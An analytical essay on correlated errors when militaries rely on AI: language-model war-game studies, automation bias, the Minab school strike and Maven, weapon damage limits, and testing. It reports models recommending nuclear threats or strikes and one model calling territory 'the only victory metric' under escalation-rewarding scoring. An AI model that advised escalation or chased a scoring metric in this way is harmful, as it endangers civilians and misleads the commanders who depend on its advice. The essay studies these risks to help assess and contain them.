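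The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In one game, GPT-5.2's written reasoning described territory as "the only victory metric". People might have escalated under these rules too, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) comes closest to a failed replication. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, using AI players that wrote their own moves and set their own aims. The states avoided war, even after the analysts gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes followed only when the analysts told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms.

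League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the goal may not have caused the change. They also cannot tell whether their results differ from Payne's because of the goals or because their players wrote their own moves. But the danger remains even if goals cause the escalation, because a staff would normally give its adviser a goal.

### Asking the same question five times

Payne played roughly one game for each pairing and scenario, which is too few to separate a model's tendency from luck. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models every question five times. Four were American, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four were Chinese. The 76 escalation scenarios offered five choices: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear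 force.

No model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats were much more common. Nuclear threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

These results look much milder than Payne's, partly because he counted whole games. If two players each had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each move, independently of earlier moves, at least one would do so in nearly half of all 16-turn games. According to the LessWrong critique, tactical strikes or worse made up at most 11% of any model's moves in Payne's games.

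A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The Chinese model DeepSeek was the least consistent, with full agreement on 25% of questions, and 78% of its nuclear answers were to questions that it answered differently in another run. Gemini was the most consistent, with full agreement on 72%, but it also chose nuclear use most often. An assessor should not treat consistency as a sign of safety, because a consistent model is more likely to give many headquarters the same bad advice at once.

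The amount of variation depends on a setting called temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature that allows a good deal of randomness. If a force lowered the temperature, its copies of the model would probably agree more often, but their advice would be no better. The assessor should test the model at the temperature the force will use.

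### Do models lean the same way more than people do?

Copies of one model share its tendencies. It is harder to tell whether models from different companies do, because they can recommend nuclear threats at different rates but in the same crises. ERNIE made nuclear recommendations at a much lower rate than GLM, but if all of them came in crises where GLM made one too, ERNIE would be no check on GLM in those crises.

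Jensen and colleagues found significant differences between the answers of 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models in the escalation scenarios. This is some evidence against a single shared tendency, but the comparison does not show how often two models erred in the same scenarios. They published all the answers, so an assessor could calculate how often any two models chose nuclear options in the same scenarios.

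Changes to a scenario often moved several models in the same direction. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Across all eight, the average rate of choosing them was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike made three models significantly more likely to choose a nuclear option and none significantly less likely. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a dispute over Greenland, where all eight models tested escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion.

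Models that respond alike may still be right. North Korea, for example, might have strategic reasons to make threats that the United States would not make. But if the same alarming language appears in reports to many headquarters, buying models from several companies may give less protection than their different average rates suggest.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest a common cause in the training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy dwells on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible and could apply to rival states' models too, but Panda and Reddie did not test it. League and Dawson's results suggest that the goals given to the models may matter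 as much as their training.

People also make shared errors in war games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both of the 2024 studies, describes one in *Neither Pandora’s box nor a panacea*. In a game set on the brink of nuclear war, players received a cyber weapon of uncertain effect. Many overestimated its effect, which made them more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear arsenal. Players with little nuclear expertise were the most likely to do this. A human staff can therefore reduce the error by including people with different training, whereas changing the simulated players' backgrounds made no significant difference in Lamparth's study.

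On this evidence, copies of one model probably lean the same way more than separate human teams do, although no study has measured this directly. It is unknown whether models from different companies also do so, because only Lamparth and colleagues included a human group, and all their models came from OpenAI.

### Objections to the simulations

Invented scenarios leave out much of what a government would know and could do. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. In those 14 answers, they always proposed cooperation with conditions. A fixed list of moves can therefore make a model look more extreme than its advice would be in practice.

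Small changes in wording can also alter the results. Lamparth and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) as showing that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese. Any single score is therefore unreliable. This sensitivity is also a weakness in actual use, because officers will word their questions differently too. If every headquarters uses the same standard instructions, one badly chosen sentence could bias all the advice in the same way.

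A model may also treat the exercise as a game, or repeat history it has learned. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions had real consequences, but could not make them treat the crisis as real. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the state of the game. An assessor can present the same crisis once as an exercise and once as a live event, then compare the advice. If the advice differs, the exercise is a poor guide to live use.

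The most serious problem for this assessment is that there are no agreed right answers. A nuclear threat might end one crisis and start a war in another, and experts may disagree about which would happen. Counting threats measures how forceful a model is, but not how often it is mistaken or how often two models make the same mistake.

### A more useful test

An assessor can avoid much of this problem by building a known mistake into each crisis. These steps borrow from the studies above and add what they lack:

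1. Write each crisis in two versions. In one, a report of an attack is true. In the other it is false, and the file contains evidence that a careful reader could use to discover this. Recommending retaliation for the false attack is a clear error, and so is dismissing the real one, so a model cannot pass by always advising restraint.
2. Give both versions to many copies of the model, to models from other companies and to separate teams of officers. The models should have the instructions, documents and tools that they would have in service.
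3. Let the players write their own moves, ask for more information and offer concessions. Give them realistic goals and do not award points for escalation.
4. Change details that should not matter, such as the language or the order of the reports, and see whether the advice changes. Then add evidence that should matter, and check that it does.
5. Include accidents by the player's own side, and record whether the model advises admitting them.
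6. For every crisis, record which players made the error. Calculate how often two copies, two different models and two human teams go wrong together.

The last step could change the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that the model errs in 10% of the crises with false reports and human teams err in 15%. Two copies of the model err together in 9% of these crises, and two human teams do in 3%. The correlation between errors is about 0.89 for the copies and 0.06 for the teams. A single headquarters might reasonably prefer the model, but a force that relies on two headquarters to check each other would miss three times as many errors with the model as with human teams.

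A few dozen crises would be too few to measure a joint error rate as low as the human teams' 3%. Repeating the same crisis a thousand times would show how much a model's answers vary, but not how often it errs across different crises. The assessor needs a few hundred different false reports, some of them in crises where war already seems likely.

The results apply only to the version tested. League and Dawson recommend using one version of the model throughout a study, because a supplier's update could change the results partway through. The assessor should also keep the test crises secret, so that they do not enter training data, and repeat the test before the staff receive an updated model.

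## Judging whether a person can catch the error in time

A model that gives bad advice in such tests might still be safe to use if an officer reliably catches its mistakes. Many armed forces count on this, and some have policies that require human judgement over the use of force. An assessor can put three questions to any human check:

1. Does the reviewer have enough time to notice the error, understand it and stop the action?
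2. Does the reviewer have information that did not come from the system under review?
3. Does the reviewer have the authority to refuse, and does a refusal stop the action?

A single "no" makes the check unreliable. The Patriot operator who approved the shot at the F/A-18 in 2003 was free to refuse, but he had very little time and did not examine the computer's information. Petrov had his own reasons to doubt the Soviet satellites, but those reasons would have been little use if he had had only ten seconds to think of them.

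### A time budget for one officer

Suppose a program recommends targets to one officer, and each strike goes ahead 30 minutes after the recommendation unless the officer stops it. The recommendation takes one minute to arrive and an order to stop takes two minutes to reach the unit, which leaves 27 minutes for review. A proper review takes four minutes on average, so the officer seems to have plenty of time.

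But each recommendation has to wait for the ones ahead of it. The officer can review 15 an hour. If a recommendations arrive per hour, the average time W from arrival to the end of the review is:

W = 60 ÷ (15 − a) minutes

When arrivals are random and reviews vary widely in length, the chance that a review ends too late is e^(−27 ÷ W), where e is about 2.718. This is a standard result for queues.

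| Recommendations per hour | Share of the officer's time in use | Average wait and review | Reviews that end too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 7 minutes | 2% |
| 10 | 67% | 12 minutes | 11% |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 26% |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes | 64% |
| 16 | Over 100% | Keeps growing | Eventually nearly all |

An officer who is busy 80% of the time appears to have some capacity left, yet a quarter of the reviews come too late.

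A shared error makes the queue worse because it can produce many false recommendations at once. If 30 arrive together and each review takes four minutes, the officer finishes six in time and the other 24 strikes go ahead. The officer might notice that all 30 have the same fault and stop them together, if the system allows that. Otherwise, the officer would probably hurry. At 30 seconds each, all 30 reviews would fit into 15 minutes, but only because the officer was reading little more than the program's own summaries and no longer checking separate information.

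An assessor should time real officers as they review recommendations at the rate expected in wartime, with some arriving in bursts, and record when the officers stop opening the underlying files.

### How readily people follow a machine's advice

Officers who have enough time to check a machine's output may still not check it. Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake: people act on a machine's wrong advice, or they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

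Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the first kind with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries on four continents. In Russia and China they surveyed only city dwellers. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice pictures, they had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten more, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden. After most answers, they received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random. They could then change their answer.

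Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. Random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, so they probably changed it in nearly half of the cases where the advice disagreed with them. They followed a well-tested human analyst more often than a well-tested AI, but when the adviser was still in testing, they followed the AI more often.

The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to people who know a little about AI and overestimate how well they understand it. The 16% figure is the least certain because few participants scored near the top and it comes from a fitted curve.

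Switching is also not always an error, since someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. On average, participants identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than chance.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured errors directly in *What is Human in Judgment?* In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They used only the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and trust in AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians switched about equally often for both.

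Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Earlier surveys had asked cadets for their opinions of AI. The result is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training made the difference, because fewer than half of the invited cadets took part and the civilians had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

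Both experiments probably understate the problem in real use. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a staff officer may see the machine's conclusion first. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these mistakes with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Staff may therefore give little scrutiny to the rare errors of a program that is right 99% of the time.

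Orders can have the same effect as automation bias. Early reports about Lavender, a program that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected fighters, described staff approving targets within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the main issue was how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report in the Israeli magazine *+972* that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" although the program was wrong up to 10% of the time. If commanders had accepted that error rate, better training for reviewers would have changed little, because the reviewers would have been following the rules.

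### When reviewers acquire the machine's error

Extra reviewers are a weak safeguard if they all look at the same output. More than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps the US military plan strikes (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). They do different jobs and do not all see the same recommendations, but one mistake in the system could still reach many of them.

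Neither experiment measured whether participants misjudged the same pictures, so this example is invented. Suppose three reviewers each misjudge 10% of cases, independently. They then start using a program that is wrong in 5% of cases. Each reviewer errs 2% of the time when the program is right, and when it is wrong, each accepts its output at the rate in the first column. The 8% and 18% rows use the cadets' and civilians' switching rates.

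| Wrong outputs that each reviewer accepts | Errors per reviewer | Correlation between two reviewers | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program in use | 10% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 8% | 2.3% | 0.01 | 0.003% |
| 18% | 2.8% | 0.04 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 4.4% | 0.26 | 0.63% |
| 90% | 6.4% | 0.61 | 3.6% |

In every row of the table, each reviewer is more accurate with the program than without it. But if reviewers accept more than about 27% of its wrong outputs, all three err together more often than they did without it. A headquarters that tracked only individual error rates would see the improvement and miss this danger. The table also understates the risk, because it assumes that each reviewer decides independently whether to believe a wrong output, whereas a convincing mistake would tend to fool all three.

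Now suppose the third reviewer works from the original evidence, never sees the program's output, and still errs in 10% of cases, independently of the other two. If the others each accept half of the wrong outputs, all three are wrong in 0.13% of cases instead of 0.63%, even though the third reviewer makes more than twice as many mistakes as either colleague.

Officials did this when they went back to the underlying intelligence on the Chinese ship, but reviewers may not think to do so. Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor analysts have always left out where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see the source. Shanahan adds that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they are reading. An assessor can pick a few recent reports and ask the reviewer to name, for each report, one piece of evidence that did not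 pass through the program.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* cites Iranian state media reports that 168 children and 14 adults died. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a United Nations mission's figure of 157 deaths. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces hit the school and that this was a war crime.

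The school's site had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and the US target database still listed it as military. The New York Times (2026) found that the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool with no link to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

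**Time.** The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in its first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). If a proper check takes 20 minutes (an invented figure), checking 1,000 targets takes 333 hours, which is a day's work for about 14 people working around the clock. But the base was probably on a list that the military had built up over decades, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers would have looked over such targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. In 48 hours, seven people working around the clock could have checked all 1,000. The volume therefore did not rule out a proper review, but the review needed enough staff. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports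 that Central Command, which runs the war, had its civilian-harm team cut from ten people to one.

Reviewers are more likely to catch an error if they have information from a separate source. According to Albergotti, reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had "little reason to doubt" the target. Rechecking the original evidence doesn't help when that evidence is years old. Comparing a current satellite picture with an old one would have shown new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school.

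Cohen writes that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date, and two of his sources said they did so for "expediency". These commanders had the authority to refuse and had been given a reason to. An analyst had also noticed a change the commanders needed to know about, but the analyst's note never reached them. The warnings concerned more than one target, so the same neglected records could have misled reviewers about many sites on the same day.

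Accounts of Maven's role differ. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target lists and said that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg report in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed overreliance on AI, along with old imagery and staff cuts. EconoTimes, also citing Bloomberg, adds that Maven recommended the school site as a target. These accounts are compatible, since Maven could have recommended the site because a person had labelled it military. There is good evidence that Maven sped up the day's strikes and that the target data were out of date, but nobody has established whether staff would have spotted the school without Maven.

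Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which develops Maven, have since made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says that Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, point out inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Analysts also get more public information, and the military has tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets. Maven still cannot correct the official database. The changes should give reviewers better information, but commanders had already bypassed warnings before the school strike, so another warning will help only if someone has to resolve it before a strike can go ahead.

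The military has also been slow to learn from the error. Cohen's sources said that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. They also said that only a handful of officers could see the findings from the investigators' interviews. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Either way, most of the people choosing targets in the same war could not use the findings.

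### When a human check does harm

People can also reject a machine's correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report this in about 45% of trials for both cadets and civilians, far more often than automation bias. The figure is misleading, because it appears to include people who had agreed with the AI from the start. The AI was presumably right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, and the cadets kept their own answer in 229 of those, which would be nearly 90%. Since they got 77% of the practice pictures right, most of them had probably already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

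Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes, writing that its Aegis system identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification. The official investigation does not support that account, because Aegis could not identify aircraft types. The crew did, however, overlook the system's accurate altitude data.

A check can also take too long. Suppose a ship detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 700 metres a second. The missile will arrive in about 29 seconds. If an interceptor needs 15 seconds to launch and reach it, the crew has less than 14 seconds to decide. ARI, an American policy group, proposed in 2026 that US law give a person at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for defences that must react faster. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obviously wrong shot, but it is less time than participants in the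 aircraft experiments were given to compare three shapes, and far too little to consult a second source.

Whether approval is worth the delay depends on how many alarms are real. The earlier Patriot illustration had nine real missiles and about four false alarms. Suppose that requiring approval prevents 80% of mistaken shots but delays the defence too long to stop 30% of real missiles. Approval would then prevent about three mistaken shots and let through about three missiles. With 900 real missiles and the same four false alarms, it would still prevent about three mistaken shots but let through 270 missiles.

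For a defence that must act within seconds, the useful human decision is an officer's earlier choice to turn on automatic fire. The assessor should ask how long the officer has to decide, whether the report of an attack came from the same system, and whether the officer can refuse to turn on automatic fire or turn it off later. Like the test for language models, any trial of human reviewers should include real attacks as well as false alarms.

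## Designing systems so that a shared error stays small

When nobody can catch a machine's error in time, the harm depends on how much the machine can do before it stops, which Scharre calls its damage potential. This depends on the hazard of the task (how heavily armed the weapon is, and against what), how long the failure goes uncorrected, and the weapon's rate of fire, ammunition and reach. Because weapons of the same type share software flaws, he adds up the damage potential of all those in use at once.

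Leaving hazard and reach aside, the largest number of wrong attacks that a flaw could cause is roughly:

N × (m or r × t, whichever is smaller)

Here N is the number of weapons with the flaw, m is the number of missiles each one carries, r is the number each can fire in an hour, and t is the number of hours until someone stops them. Suppose that 50 drones carry six missiles each and fire one every ten minutes, and that their controllers need half an hour to stop them. Each drone could fire three missiles in that time, so the fleet could make 150 wrong attacks. If the controllers took half as long, the total would halve, but loading four missiles instead of six would not change it. An assessor should find out which limit takes effect first before paying to tighten either.

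### Three ways to attack a radar

Scharre compares anti-radar weapons that could all use the same seeker, the part that recognises a target. An aircrew fires the HARM missile at a known or likely radar, whereas the Harpy finds one itself. A reusable autonomous drone could patrol for most of a day, attack several radars and fly home. Scharre also considers a drone that sends a picture of each target to a controller and waits for approval to attack.

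Suppose a flaw makes the seeker mistake civilian radars for enemy ones. The last column of the table uses three invented numbers. It assumes that 100 weapons of each kind are in use, each drone carries four missiles, and people authorise ten attacks before anyone recognises the error.

| Weapon | What a person decides | Time in the air | Wrong attacks, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | To fire at one known or likely radar | About 4½ minutes | 10 |
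| Harpy | To launch it into an area | Over 2½ hours | 100 |
| Drone that needs approval | To attack one particular radar | 8–24 hours | 10 |
| Autonomous drone | To send it on patrol | 8–24 hours | 400 |

Even ten is probably too high for the HARM, because a civilian radar would have to be in the seeker's view during those few minutes. Harpy operators can stop launching more Harpys, but they may be unable to recall those already in the air.

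The drones were hypothetical when Scharre wrote in 2016, but Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) describe AI-enabled autonomous weapons as already in use in several domains. An assessor should also count possible wrong attacks across all weapon types that share a component, which is a wider count than Scharre's. If the HARM, the Harpy and the autonomous drone shared a seeker, one flaw could cause up to 510 wrong attacks, and reviewing each type separately would not reveal that total.

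Cost and production capacity limit such totals, which is why Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) argue in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* that autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term. But they define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths, and a rival might go to war over a few dozen deaths.

### Limits on area, time and ammunition

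These limits work even if nobody knows what the flaw is. Loading one missile per drone instead of four would cut the number of possible mistaken attacks from 400 to 100, but each drone would then have no missiles left after one shot in a real battle.

Limiting flight time has a similar drawback. If civilian radars are spread evenly, the number the drones encounter depends on how many drones fly and for how long. Sending half as many drones for half as long would cut that number to a quarter, but the drones would also find only a quarter as many enemy radars.

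Limiting the area where weapons can operate can keep them away from a border or a rival's bases, but the enemy may learn where the boundary is and put its radars outside it. The limit also relies on navigation, so a false satellite signal could lead every drone across the boundary at the same time. A timer that disarms the weapon is harder to spoof.

A fleet can fire a large salvo by mistake even if each weapon is limited. If 100 drones may each fire one missile and all see the same false target, they can fire 100 missiles at once. A commander who thinks the rival would respond to ten missiles could arm only five drones at a time and let the others search and report. This would keep the first salvo to five even without radio contact, as long as the drones cannot arm themselves. The drawback is that an unarmed drone may find a real target and be unable to attack it.

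### Staged updates and separate sensors

A force can install an update on a few units first, as CrowdStrike now does, so that a bad one does not disable or mislead the whole fleet. This trial reveals a flaw only if something triggers it in that time. If the trigger occurs about once a year, a one-week trial has about a 2% chance of including it. A longer trial is more likely to reveal flaws, but it keeps most of the fleet on the old version for longer, including any weakness an enemy has already discovered. Running two versions at once can also cause new failures. Knight Capital's losses began when a technician failed to install new code on one of eight servers. An assessor should therefore test the old and new versions together.

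Using different kinds of sensor guards against glare, cloud and other conditions that cause errors in one kind. But requiring the sensors to agree means missing more attacks. Suppose a heat sensor and a radar each miss 5% of real missiles, independently. A defence that fires only when both detect a missile will miss 9.75% of them. If it fires when either one does, it will miss only 0.25%, but it will act on the false alarms of both. Requiring agreement therefore suits a drone searching for targets, which can usually wait, better than a ship's last defence against a missile.

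### Why several suppliers help less than expected

Running different software on different units should keep one programming mistake from affecting all of them. In N-version programming, separate teams each write their own version of a program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority result. The method works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents forty years later.

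Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of the missile-interceptor program. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

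Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if the failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities. One fault concerned the angle formed by three points on a straight line, which is either 0 or 180 degrees depending on which point it is measured from. Some programmers forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson thought the students had misunderstood the geometry. They did not blame the specification,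 which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, review the standard explanation for why separately written programs fail together, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a program picked at random fails on a given input. The chance that two such programs both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs. If their failures were independent, it would be the square of the average θ, which is smaller whenever difficulty varies.

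For example, suppose that no program ever fails on 99% of inputs, and that each has a 10% chance of failing on any given input in the other 1%. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. Two programs will fail together on one input in 10,000, even if neither programmer copied from the other. That is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent, when they would fail together on one input in a million.

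Products bought from two companies can fail in the same way, because a defence ministry usually gives both companies the same requirements and the products meet the same difficult situations. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists further causes of shared failures: the same misreading of an ambiguous specification, similar designs and shared working practices. Companies that build on language models may also introduce errors that those models have in common.

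The same theory implies that two programs can fail together even less often than independent programs would, if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. A ministry buying two programs could therefore ask one company to identify aircraft by their shape and another by their flight path. Almeida and colleagues found that pairing programs written by language models with each other, or with older human-written ones, could improve reliability, though the gain varied with the task and the programming language. They also cite a later experiment with human programmers in which better training and stable specifications greatly reduced shared failures.

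Knight and Leveson tested the method on only one task, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. They advised against relying on it where lives are at stake until there was more evidence. They did not conclude that it is useless, however, and suggested that more versions might make up for the shared faults. Each added version costs more money. AI has made writing them much cheaper, but someone still has to test and maintain each one.

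### Automatic halts without a referee

A system can also run two programs and stop when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by too much, the system disconnects and backup procedures take over. On the railways around Gothenburg, signals turn red when two programs disagree. Nobody has to work out which program is wrong, but this safeguard fails when both make the same mistake.

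An automatic halt responds to what the machines do, such as firing more than five missiles in a minute, so it can work even when they all make the same error. Stock exchanges use such halts when prices move too quickly. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania notes that American markets introduced them for individual shares after the Flash Crash of 2010. Scharre writes that a handful of these halts occur on an average day, but that more than 1,000 occurred on one day in August 2015.

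An exchange can stop every trader at once because none of them can trade without it. No one has that power over two states at war, and Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he did not know how anyone could put a speed limit on warfare.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law nevertheless sees market halts as a promising model for military AI. A state would have to impose such a halt on itself, but even a one-sided halt could end an exchange of fire that continues only because each side responds to the other. If the attack is real, however, the state's weapons will stop firing while the enemy continues. An enemy who learns the threshold could also send decoys to trigger the halt and then attack. One compromise is to let halted units shoot down incoming missiles but attack nothing else. As with the Patriot's rules, this protects an aircraft only if the computer does not misclassify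 it as a missile.

The halt needs to count shots across the whole fleet and run separately from the program it is meant to stop. It cannot prevent the first salvo, because it counts shots only after the machines fire them.

Restarting a halted system is also risky. After a Patriot shot down the British Tornado in 2003, crews kept their batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. When a false missile track appeared on 2 April, one crew brought its battery to "ready". According to Scharre, the battery was still set to fire automatically, and the operator either did not know this or had forgotten. The battery fired at once and hit the F/A-18. In other accounts, the operator approved the shot. If Scharre is right, the crew ended the halt without meaning to fire. A safer design would restart in a mode that requires a person to approve each shot.

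### When a weapon loses contact

In 1999, a missile crew over Serbia saw the outline of a church in the picture from the missile's nose. Three seconds before impact, one of them steered the missile into an empty field. The crew could do this only because they still had contact with the missile, and an enemy will try to jam such links.

A drone that loses contact can keep fighting, or hold fire and fly home. Holding fire limits a shared error, but ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) explains why commanders will resist it. Autonomy is especially valuable where communications fail, but AI models are also most fragile there, and no person can step in. If every drone goes home when it loses contact, one powerful jammer could send them all home. A surveillance force might accept that, but holding fire is not safe for a ship under missile attack.

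The safe state also has to work without whatever has just failed. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, the three active reactors at Fukushima shut down as designed, but their cores still needed cooling. The tsunami flooded 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators, and the pumps lost power. A drone that needs satellite navigation to return home when it loses radio contact has a similar weakness, because the same jamming may block both.

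A drone that stays armed and stops obeying commands can cause trouble even if it never fires. Scharre credits the researcher John Borrie with the point that such weapons could amount to an accidental minefield, but over a much wider area. A timer that disarms them would also help here.

### Containing failures in automated command

Limits on individual weapons may not be enough if one faulty program commands all of them. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that armed forces now have a safeguard because officers and soldiers can question, delay or refuse an order. Automated units might simply carry it out. In some new designs, one crewed aircraft directs several drones. Next, a lead drone would receive an order such as "suppress the air defences in that sector" and divide the work among a swarm. As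 programs replace people at higher levels, each program controls more of the force, so a hacker, a plotter or an error in one program could misdirect more units.

Torges borrows three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command:

- **Integrity of command:** units act only on genuine orders, which they check by cryptographic means.
- **Containment:** no single point of command can reach too much of the force, and the points do not all share one vulnerability.
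- **Soundness of command:** more than one party must agree to commit the force, or units refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

He expects commanders to accept the first two, which protect their control, and often to resist the third, which restricts it.

Integrity of command offers little protection against shared errors, because a mistaken program with proper authority sends genuine orders. Containment is more useful, but only if the force is divided among several programs that differ from one another. Suppose ten programs each command a tenth of the force, and each makes a serious error on 1% of days. If their errors are independent, two or more will err on the same day only about 0.4% of the time. If they are copies of one program and receive the same data, all ten will err together on 1% of days, and dividing the force will have achieved nothing. Using different programs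 has a military drawback, because a commander who wants to use the whole force at once must coordinate all ten.

Torges may overrate humans as a safeguard. On the Vincennes, several people passed on a false identification without checking it. A unit's power to refuse orders helps against a shared error only when the unit has information that the commander lacks.

### What testing can prove

US policy, as quoted by the security news site The Cipher Brief, requires "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic operational tests. A test record without failures is stronger evidence the more trials it covers. If a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 10,000, this chance falls to 5% at about 30,000 trials. A tester who sees no failures in 30,000 representative trials can therefore say with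 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one failure occurs, the same claim requires about 47,000 trials.

Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report a statement by Project Maven that its program has accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. At that pace, this error rate would produce a wrong target every two days on average. Scharre cites an official estimate that the 60 Patriot batteries in Iraq could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At the same rate, a million observations would produce 100 errors.

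The trials also have to be independent. If 100 identical units each face the same 300 situations, the tester has 30,000 results but probably only 300 independent trials. If there are no failures, those trials support a failure rate below 1%. Small tests can also miss bad programs. The worst program in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on about 1% of the million inputs but had passed its 200 acceptance tests. A program with that failure rate has about a 14% chance of passing 200 tests.

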